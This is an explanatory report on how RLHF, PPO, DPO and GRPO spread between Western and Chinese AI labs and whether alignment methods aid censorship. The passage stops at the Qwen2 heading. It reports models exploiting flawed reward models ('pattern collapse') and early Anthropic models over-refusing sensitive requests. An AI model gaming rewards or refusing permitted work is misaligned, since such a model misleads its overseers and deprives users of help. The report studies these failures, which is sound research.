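# Which way alignment techniques travel between Western and Chinese AI research

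## What is being transferred, and why does the direction matter?

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. It holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built from the same Llama model, answered in two sentences.

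Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason better. An alignment technique is a post-training method that steers a model towards whatever behaviour its developer has chosen. This includes teaching a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or to avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

American and Chinese laboratories both work on alignment, using many of the same tools. Some people worry that if Western researchers publish better ways to make a model obey, the Chinese state, which requires public AI services to uphold its official values, may use them to make models politically obedient. The direction of transfer matters because this worry assumes that the tools travel from Western papers to Chinese censors.

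### From base model to assistant

The standard sequence dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022 and whose method it reused for ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the base model by continuing its next-word training on only prompts paired with good replies. For InstructGPT, people wrote most of the replies by hand, and about 10,000 examples were enough to train the model to answer prompts.

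The next item is preference data. Many qualities of a good answer are hard to specify in advance, but a person who sees two answers to the same prompt can usually say which is better. Raters make this comparison for thousands of prompts, and the prompts, answers and verdicts form a preference dataset.

Raters cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments. This reward model is usually a modified copy of the fine-tuned model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how much the raters would like the answer. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model.

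In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to more prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only roughly approximates the raters' preferences and the language model can learn to score well with answers they would dislike. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimization) for the final stage. DPO (direct preference optimization), from Stanford, skips the reward model, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a simpler variant of PPO.

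Training recipes have since grown. As Lambert describes it, Tülu 3 used about a million example answers, a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, so that this last stage needs no reward model. DeepSeek's R1 made reinforcement learning on checkable problems the centre of the recipe, and its last stage mixed such problems with ordinary preference rewards. The same methods therefore train both reasoning and obedience, and an algorithm published for mathematics becomes an alignment technique when someone uses it with a different reward.

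Developers can also control a model without further training, with filters and instructions at run time. A system prompt is hidden text that the model receives before the user's question. A classifier checks the question or the answer and can block it. In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel cite a line that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's system prompt in the months before the 2024 American election, instructing the model to refuse general questions about voting procedures. Such controls require few resources, but users get round them more easily than training.

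### Five channels

A technique can move from one laboratory to another in several forms, and each form leaves the recipient with a different amount of work.

- A paper carries the idea and often the settings. The reader still has to build the thing and find the data.
- A dataset carries judgements. Whoever trains a reward model on somebody else's preference data takes over those raters' tastes, unless they relabel it.
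- Code carries a working implementation, including small tricks that decide whether training is stable.
- Model outputs are the answers of a finished model, which another developer collects as training material. This is distillation in the loose sense. Tülu 3's example answers came partly from OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- Weights are the trained parameters themselves. The recipient gets the result of all earlier training without having to know how anyone did it, and can train further from there.

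*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a similar list of what AI researchers can choose to release: insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. The list does not include model outputs, which differ from the other items because a company can release them by selling access to its product, without publishing anything.

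A single project can draw on every channel. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented software for running post-training across many processors. They took PPO and DPO from papers and built on three software packages, Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed. To test their system, they started from the weights of Meta's Llama 2 and trained a reward model on about 200,000 comparisons, some from a dataset that the American company Anthropic had released. They had GPT-4 judge the answers. If Anthropic had kept its dataset private, that would not have stopped the other imports.

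### The censor's toolkit

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the worry about censorship. Sarah Ball of LMU Munich and Phil Hackemann, an independent researcher, presented the position paper at ICML in July. They start from the observation that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic tools". RLHF fits a model to its raters' preferences, whether or not those preferences are benign. Whoever picks the values therefore decides whether the finished system protects people or silences them.

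They then describe three stages at which a developer can shape a model. Filtering the text before the first training run requires control of the whole pipeline and enormous computing power, but it has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat facts that were not in its training data. Post-training requires access to the weights and moderate resources. A censor could choose sympathetic raters or curate the preference data, and with methods that train from a written list of principles, the censor would only have to rewrite the list. Run-time controls are the quickest to change and the most superficial.

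Ball and Hackemann rely largely on press reports for evidence. According to one, China's internet regulator makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Their other main case is from the United States, where Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from his chatbot Grok, and its answers changed after edits to the system prompt. These cases show that governments and owners steer models politically, but they are weaker evidence about technique, because a company can meet a quota of refusals with a keyword filter and the Grok edits required no training.

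Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because badly aligned chatbots have already featured in reported suicides, criminals could exploit unguarded models, and the stakes rise as systems act with less supervision. They ask for independent audits, tests that reveal what a model suppresses, competition between providers, and more candour from researchers about misuse. Wang and Göksel make the stronger claim that all alignment is censorship, which they define as any intentional suppression of content by states or companies, though they don't consider it always objectionable. Their remedies include transparency reports and models with open data. Both pairs want more disclosure, and neither objects to publishing.

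### What an objection to publishing must add

The argument that Western researchers should publish less because these methods can serve censors depends on the premise that Western publications give censors something they would otherwise lack. Ball and Hackemann neither state nor defend this premise. Without it the argument fails, because withholding a paper does not keep the method from a censor who already has it or would soon find it.

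Shevlane and Dafoe worked out the relevant concepts for AI misuse in general, after the dispute over OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the release of its language model GPT-2. Their key concept is counterfactual possession, which is whether someone who means harm would get the knowledge even without the publication. He might discover it independently or learn it from others like him. If he would not, publication helps him only if he can understand and apply what he reads. Publication therefore helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", among people skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves.

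Where Chinese developers sit relative to that zone is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between DeepSeek and a small company that needs a compliant customer-service bot. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show how easy it was, but they worked after OpenAI had published its research. Their success shows that they could absorb a result, which is a much weaker ability than being able to discover one. A Chinese copy of a Western method likewise shows only that its developers could absorb the result.

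Researchers often excuse publishing a result by saying that another group would publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this reason from their framework because they think a researcher should ask which decision he would want the whole field to adopt. The exclusion works for a field that could in principle adopt a common rule. It works less well when the other group is a Chinese laboratory subject to the censor's orders, because that laboratory's result is then a case of independent discovery, which Shevlane and Dafoe do count.

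Alignment research also travels from China to the West, as the paper about the censor's toolkit shows. Ball and Hackemann define alignment as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values", quoting *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). That survey comes mainly from Peking University, where its four equal first authors and its corresponding author are based, with co-authors at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Ji and colleagues credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind in London. Ball and Hackemann also list DeepSeek's GRPO among the reinforcement learning algorithms open to misuse. Most of the post-training methods they name are American, but a Western ban on publication would not have kept GRPO from anyone in China.

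### Whose work is it?

To determine direction, this report classifies work as Western or Chinese by the institutions on the paper's first page at the time of publication, regardless of the authors' nationality. Work by a Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore counts as Western. Institutions are the basis because they decide what to release, and any objection to publishing is addressed to them. This rule misses the knowledge people take with them when they change jobs, but no publication policy could stop that.

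Some institutions are hard to classify as Western or Chinese, such as Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations from 20,549 papers at two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. They list the laboratory separately from Microsoft and describe it as based in China. It ranks first among companies for papers written jointly with universities, with 612 papers, ahead of Alibaba with 544 and the rest of Microsoft with 407. They count six Chinese and four American institutions in the top ten, but counting this laboratory as American would make it five each. Its papers are best labelled mixed, with both owner and location stated.

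Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singapore internet company, is a third-country case regardless of whose work its papers build on. The methods and models a paper uses often come from a different country than the lab that produced it. For instance, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) corrects a bias in DeepSeek's GRPO and trains a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Another difficulty is that members of open-source teams may list an affiliation with no country. On the first page of the OpenRLHF paper, three of the seven authors, including the first, give only "OpenRLHF Team". The page also names ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba, all Chinese companies. Since every institution with a country is Chinese, the paper counts as Chinese work. The survey from Peking University is Chinese-led mixed work because its lead authors are based in Beijing and others are not.

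### Three senses of dependence

People who say that Chinese AI depends on Western alignment research may mean any of three things.

Someone who calls a method Western may mean that it first appeared in the West. Dates and first papers settle this permanently. A laboratory in Hangzhou that runs PPO in 2026 is, in this sense, using an American invention, even if its engineers learned it from a Chinese textbook and run it on Chinese software.

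They may mean present input, which is what a developer takes in from abroad now: new papers, downloaded data, a foreign model's answers and foreign weights. Technical reports and training configurations are the evidence for it. The OpenRLHF experiment in 2024 had plenty of it. A method of Western origin can involve almost no present input once it has become common knowledge.

Or they may mean that Chinese developers would be stuck, or at least much slower, without the Western contribution. Heavy use of Western work today does not prove this, because people download what is free and convenient, and a team that trains on Llama 2 may be able to switch to Qwen within a week. Testing the claim requires knowing whether Chinese groups have produced equivalents, whether they have found new methods of their own, and how long they took when a Western laboratory kept its method secret.

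The objection to publishing leaves out a premise it needs, that Chinese developers could not easily replace future Western methods. Nobody can withdraw the InstructGPT paper, but Western researchers can still decide whether to release the next method. The harm from releasing it depends on how long a Chinese developer would be delayed without it. The objection would have real force if the delay were three years, but very little if it were three months.

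## How did Chinese labs learn RLHF in 2023?

RLHF came to China through published papers. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic described the method between 2017 and April 2022, and Chinese teams began announcing chatbots trained with it in early 2023, after ChatGPT had made it famous. The papers contained the formulas and many of the settings, but little about how to stop the training from going wrong. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai worked that out largely by experiment.

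### The method as published

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on tasks that a person can judge but cannot easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A reward model learned from these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot on the reward model's scores. The backflip took about an hour of human feedback. The team used two older algorithms because OpenAI did not publish PPO until a month later.

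OpenAI researchers extended RLHF to text in 2019 and 2020, first for writing style and then for summaries. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, introduced InstructGPT, which applied the method to a wide range of instructions. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, which gave laboratories with less computing power than OpenAI a good reason to copy the method.

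#### The reward model

If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The training loss for one pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice.

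*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example of a preference pair. Asked whether it knew who the South African president was, Google's Flan-T5 answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. If a half-trained reward model scored the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the predicted probability of the rater's choice, $P$, would be 0.73 and the loss 0.31. With the scores reversed, $P$ would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. In both cases, training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other, but the push is proportional to $1 - P$, so it is nearly three times as strong when the reward model has the order wrong.

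The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both would not change the result. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted them so that the answers their raters wrote had an average score of zero.

They also collected pairs faster by having a rater rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training step. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even for the largest language model, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

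#### PPO and its two brakes

The reward model scores only finished answers, but PPO adjusts the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). Another network, the value model, therefore estimates at each token how well the answer will score. PPO compares these estimates with the outcome to calculate each token's "advantage", which measures how much better than expected the token turned out to be. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Training also updates the value model to reduce the error in its estimates.

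The algorithm comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their aim was to reuse a batch of experience for several updates without letting those updates wreck the model. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer, and let $A$ be the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

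$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token with an old probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2. Raising its probability to 0.12 makes $\rho$ equal to 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 still gives 2.4, so the model gains nothing by going further on this batch. If the advantage is −2 and the probability rises to 0.15 anyway, the minimum picks −3 over −2.4, and the mistake counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

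Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch, but many small steps can still carry it a long way. The second brake is the penalty for leaving the starting point, known as the KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Ouyang and colleagues trained on the reward

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

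where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the supervised model it started from, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs $2.3\beta$. They also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this stage, because InstructGPT had lost ground on some public language tests.

The trainer must hold four models in memory at once: the language model, a frozen copy of the initial language model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value model. For the largest InstructGPT, these add up to roughly 360 billion parameters. The language model and the value model need extra memory because training updates their weights.

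#### Anthropic's version

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version of RLHF a month after OpenAI's InstructGPT. Anthropic dropped the stage that used example answers written by people and added training against harmful requests, which OpenAI had left out. Some raters asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies, while others tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could see how harmful it could get.

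These two aims conflicted. Some early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive; for example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimization for harmlessness, which a model can easily achieve by refusing to answer. They partly fixed it by training on more requests for help. They also retrained their models about once a week on new comparisons. They weighted the KL penalty at only 0.001 and suspected it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

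Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release its harmlessness comparisons later. OpenAI did not release its preference data, which was over 96 percent English in any case.

### The missing months of 2022

No evidence has turned up that a Chinese laboratory used RLHF on a language model between the InstructGPT paper in March 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November. Chinese groups did have large models by then. Tsinghua University released the 130-billion-parameter GLM-130B in the summer of 2022, but without preference training.

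Chinese accounts of RLHF from 2023 also rely on Western examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), led from Renmin University in Beijing, explains the method through InstructGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. When the Fudan group reviewed earlier work on aligning chatbots in July 2023, the projects it described individually came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither review would include private experiments at Chinese companies, so the absence of such experiments is only weak evidence about what companies tried internally.

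The InstructGPT paper had been public for almost nine months when ChatGPT appeared, and visible Chinese work began less than three months after ChatGPT's release. The paper made it possible to copy the method, but the demand for it seems to have come from ChatGPT.

### From MOSS to Ernie Bot

Fudan opened MOSS, a chatbot with 16 billion parameters, to public testing on 20 February 2023. In April, the team released the code and weights for a base model and versions fine-tuned on example conversations, many of them written by OpenAI's models. MOSS's data covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the three aims that Anthropic researchers had set out in 2021. The documentation listed a preference model and a final version trained with it as still to come, so Fudan had planned an RLHF stage by April but had not released it.

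Tsinghua and the company Zhipu AI released ChatGLM-6B on 14 March. They wrote in its documentation that the model used technology similar to ChatGPT's and was trained with supervised fine-tuning, "feedback bootstrap" and RLHF, but did not describe their RLHF method. Zhipu published a detailed account of its pipeline only in April 2024.

Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days after ChatGLM-6B. Its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, said the techniques included supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and prompting, along with Baidu's own additions for knowledge, retrieval and dialogue. The launch came with no reference list, and without data sizes or settings, nobody outside Baidu could tell how much the RLHF contributed. The two March announcements are good evidence that Chinese developers had adopted OpenAI's vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that they had mastered the training.

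### Beaver separates help from harm

Peking University's Beaver team released its code in mid-May 2023 and described its method, Safe RLHF, in a paper that October. The team started from a reproduction of Alpaca, Stanford's instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA, and built on the RLHF of OpenAI and Anthropic. It changed how RLHF handles conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Anthropic had trained one preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and adjusted the mixture by hand. The Beaver team asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then used the ratings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They trained the language model to maximize the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. The software enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises while the expected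 cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The team still used PPO to train the language model. The project also produced the preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

Bai and colleagues had measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness and found a practical way to avoid part of it. The Beaver team went beyond replicating that work by treating the conflict as a constrained optimization problem. Like RLHF itself, their method can serve different purposes, because it can keep any measurable quality below a limit.

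### Fudan finds out why PPO collapses

The most detailed Chinese account from 2023 is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, which Zheng, Dou and colleagues released in July, sixteen months after the InstructGPT paper. Three of them were at ByteDance and the rest belonged to Fudan's language-processing group. They complained that there were no open-source implementations, that trial and error was expensive, and that earlier work had not dealt with PPO's instability. They published their own code as MOSS-RLHF.

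For English, they used Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, which by then included the harmlessness data. For Chinese, they used OpenChineseLLaMA, a LLaMA trained further on Chinese text, and hired professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs. They used GPT-4 as a second judge alongside human raters.

#### Where the reward went wrong

The reward models learned the raters' preferences only roughly. One answer to a question about the Chinese gymnast Zou Kai correctly gave his birthplace as Sichuan and his birth year as 1988. The reward model gave a far higher score to a longer answer with the wrong birthplace and year, Hunan and 1981, and a made-up appearance at the Sydney Olympics. In an English example, a confident but inaccurate reply about kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, scored higher than one that asked for more information.

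Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell how useful a reward model would be from its accuracy on test pairs. Accuracy was about as high after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave poor results when they started it from the 200-step model.

Ordinary PPO then exploited these weaknesses. The reward kept rising and the training loss stabilized, as in a successful run, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers correspondingly better. The language model had fallen into fixed patterns that earned high scores, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. They found that they could detect it with three other measurements: the answers grew longer, the model assigned higher probability to its own wording, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. They recommended monitoring these instead of the reward.

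#### PPO-max

They tested known tricks from other areas of reinforcement learning one at a time and combined the ones that worked into a recipe called PPO-max:

- normalize each reward using the running mean and spread of past rewards, then cut off extreme values;
- apply the KL penalty at every token;
- start the value model from the reward model and train it alone for a while before the language model begins to change;
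- keep only a small store of old answers, and limit the size of the gradients and of the value model's updates;
- mix in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done, to limit the loss of general language ability.

The KL penalty mattered most. Several of the other tricks kept training stable at first, but longer runs drifted towards the same collapse. A bonus for varied wording could also work, though it was very sensitive to its settings. Skipping supervised fine-tuning failed and badly damaged the model's command of language.

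Zheng and colleagues at Fudan contradicted Anthropic on the KL penalty. They used a weight of 0.05 and called the penalty critical, whereas Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had seen no significant effect at 0.001. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's main model had 52 billion parameters and Bai and colleagues had noticed that smaller models were harder to stabilize. The two groups also scaled their rewards differently, so the weights are not directly comparable. Judging by the Fudan results, a laboratory with 7-billion-parameter models would probably have failed if it had simply copied Anthropic's setting.

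#### What it achieved

PPO-max ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, human raters preferred the PPO-max model 62 percent of the time and the supervised model 5 percent, with ties making up the rest. On ordinary requests for help, the gap was much smaller, at 44 percent to 30 percent. Zheng and colleagues say the training improved how the model handled privacy, toxicity, bias and "political sensitivity". General-purpose RLHF research in China already treated political sensitivity as part of harmlessness in mid-2023.

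They also compared their models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as judge. RLHF cut the share of prompts on which the English model lost from 45 to 24 percent, and the share on which the Chinese model lost from 37 to 29 percent. They call the result comparable to ChatGPT in the introduction but concede in the evaluation that their models still lagged behind. The comparisons with supervised fine-tuning and ChatGPT show that RLHF helped, but they didn't compare PPO-max with ordinary PPO in this way, so the evidence for the individual fixes comes mainly from the training curves. They ran most of the experiments on models with 7 billion parameters and didn't test how the results change with size.

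Fudan released the PPO-max code and both reward models, so other groups, including Western ones, could avoid some of the relabelling and debugging. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still describes PPO-max as a more stable variant of PPO.

### Baichuan 2 and Qwen

By September 2023 Chinese companies were publishing their RLHF settings. Baichuan, a start-up in Beijing, released Baichuan 2 with a technical report that describes the standard four models and cites OpenAI's work for the method. The team sorted its prompts into more than 200 narrow categories to train the reward model on a wide range of requests. It trained the value model alone for 20 steps, then ran PPO for 350 iterations while lowering the KL weight from 0.2 to 0.005.

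Baichuan took the method for its reward model from abroad but trained it only on answers from its own models. The company reported that answers from other open datasets and proprietary models did not improve the reward model's accuracy.

Alibaba's first Qwen report followed at the end of the month. It also describes PPO with four models and cites Christiano, Ouyang and Bai. The Qwen team adopted Anthropic's idea of training the reward model first on a large, rough collection of comparisons and then on a smaller, better one, and InstructGPT's practice of mixing in pretraining text. The team labelled prompts with about 6,600 tags to keep them varied, sampled two answers per prompt during PPO, and trained the value model alone for 50 steps before updating the language model.

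Both companies therefore started training the value model before the policy model, as Fudan had recommended in July. They may have taken this from Fudan or discovered it while debugging their own runs. The changes in these two reports are mostly careful engineering adjustments to a design that OpenAI had published. The Beaver project changed the objective itself more than either company did.

### What replaced it

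PPO-based RLHF is now one part of a larger field. The 2025 survey still calls PPO the standard algorithm for RLHF, but also notes the computation needed to generate fresh answers throughout training. DPO needs only two models in memory instead of PPO's four. GRPO drops the value model, which Fudan, Baichuan and Alibaba had all taken extra steps to warm up.

Labs now use rewards from problems with checkable answers as well as from reward models, and they have more algorithms to choose from. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert covers PPO, then GRPO from DeepSeek, GSPO from Alibaba and CISPO from the Shanghai company MiniMax.

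## Where did DPO come from, and how did Chinese models use it?

Researchers at Stanford University introduced DPO in May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. It trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or PPO, so it avoids most of the problems that the Fudan group was then having with RLHF. Alibaba had adopted it by February 2024. In 2025 Alibaba switched to other methods for most of what it had used DPO for, while American laboratories kept using DPO, in some cases on answers generated by Alibaba's models.

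### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the goal of the last RLHF stage, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the supervised model that training started from, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. PPO searches for the best $\pi$ by sampling answers and scoring them, but the problem also has an exact solution.

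Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. As Lambert shows line by line, this equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a second distribution, minus a term that training cannot change. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is that second distribution:

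$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential gives more weight to answers with higher rewards, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model assigns them equal probability. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the best model gives the better answer a probability of 0.88. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 2$, that probability is only 0.62.

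Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier researchers with this formula. It is hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. Their own contribution was to solve the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The rest consists of probabilities that the two models can calculate. Putting it into the reward model's loss, $-\log P$, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

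$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The language model now also serves as the reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in this form. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the difference affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best model.

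### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting. After some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer is 2 higher than under the reference model, which makes the answer about seven times as likely as before. The log-probability of the rejected answer is 1 lower, so it is a little over a third as likely. The implicit scores are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. That gives a predicted probability of 0.57 for the rater's choice and a loss of 0.55. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

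DPO weights each pair's update in proportion to $1 - P$, which is 0.43 here, as ordinary reward model training does. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

One weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 4, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.55, although the model had become less likely to give the answer the rater preferred. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones no rater has seen, and the practical effect is not well understood.

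### Why it suited small teams

PPO-based RLHF keeps four models in memory, while DPO keeps two, the model being trained and a reference model. If each model has 7 billion parameters, the total is 28 billion for PPO-based RLHF and 14 billion for DPO. A team using DPO can also compute and store the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training, which Lambert says halves peak memory again.

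DPO also doesn't require the model to generate new answers during training. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning, and the loss takes only a few lines of code. The team still has to choose $\beta$ and find good pairs, but most of the fixes on Fudan's list have no counterpart in DPO.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO does not rely on how the answers in its preference pairs were produced, which makes it attractive when another model wrote them. A team without raters could therefore download and train on a dataset such as UltraFeedback, as Hugging Face did for its Zephyr model in 2023.

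Ready-made code soon followed. According to *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024), Hugging Face's TRL library supported DPO and included a demonstration on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using ranked answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. ChatLearn's *End-to-end training tutorial based on the Qwen model* demonstrates DPO with Alibaba's software and its Qwen2-7B model. The tutorial's example data are a repackaged copy of Anthropic's comparisons, so a beginner who follows it combines a Stanford algorithm and American preference data with Chinese code and weights.

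Earlier methods, including SLiC-HF and the Chinese method RRHF, also did without PPO, but they did not spread as widely as DPO. The original evidence for DPO was modest. Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion parameters on three tasks. DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text, and it matched or improved on existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue. In later comparisons that Lambert reviews, reinforcement learning did slightly better. One likely reason is that DPO trains a model on answers from other models or from older versions of itself, so the model gets no feedback on what it would write now.

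Ease of use matters more to the objection to publishing than that small gap does. Lambert considers the lower barrier to entry the most important effect of DPO and its relatives. Many engineers who could never have derived the loss can run it, which puts them in the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe described. An experienced team needed only the paper, because the whole method fits in one formula.

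### Alibaba's models, generation by generation

Alibaba's Qwen team published some account of its post-training with each generation of models, so readers can trace DPO's rise and decline at one large Chinese developer.

| Model and date of the account | Training after the first supervised stage | Pairs used for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, September 2023 | PPO | none |
| Qwen1.5, February 2024 | DPO and PPO | undisclosed |
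| Qwen2, July 2024 | DPO on a fixed dataset, then DPO on fresh answers | answers ranked by people, automatic checks or a reward model |
| Qwen2.5, December 2024 | DPO, then GRPO | about 150,000 pairs of passing and failing answers |
| Qwen3, May 2025 | GRPO on checkable problems, more supervised fine-tuning, general reinforcement learning | no DPO stage |

#### Qwen1.5

The first Qwen report appeared four months after the DPO paper and still described PPO. In February 2024 Qwen announced that it had used both methods for Qwen1.5, calling DPO "Direct Policy Optimization". The announcement gave neither the data nor the order of the two stages. It reported that the largest chat model, with 72 billion parameters, scored higher than Tülu 2 DPO 70B, from the Allen Institute for AI, on two tests judged by language models. The Qwen team therefore knew of an American model trained with DPO that was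 more than ten times the size of those Rafailov and colleagues had tested.

In an early model card on Hugging Face, the Qwen team wrote that DPO had improved the model's scores in human preference evaluation but lowered its benchmark scores, and promised to fix the problem soon. JustinLin610 later removed the passage. Researchers call this drop in benchmark scores the alignment tax, and OpenAI had already seen it with InstructGPT.

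#### Qwen2

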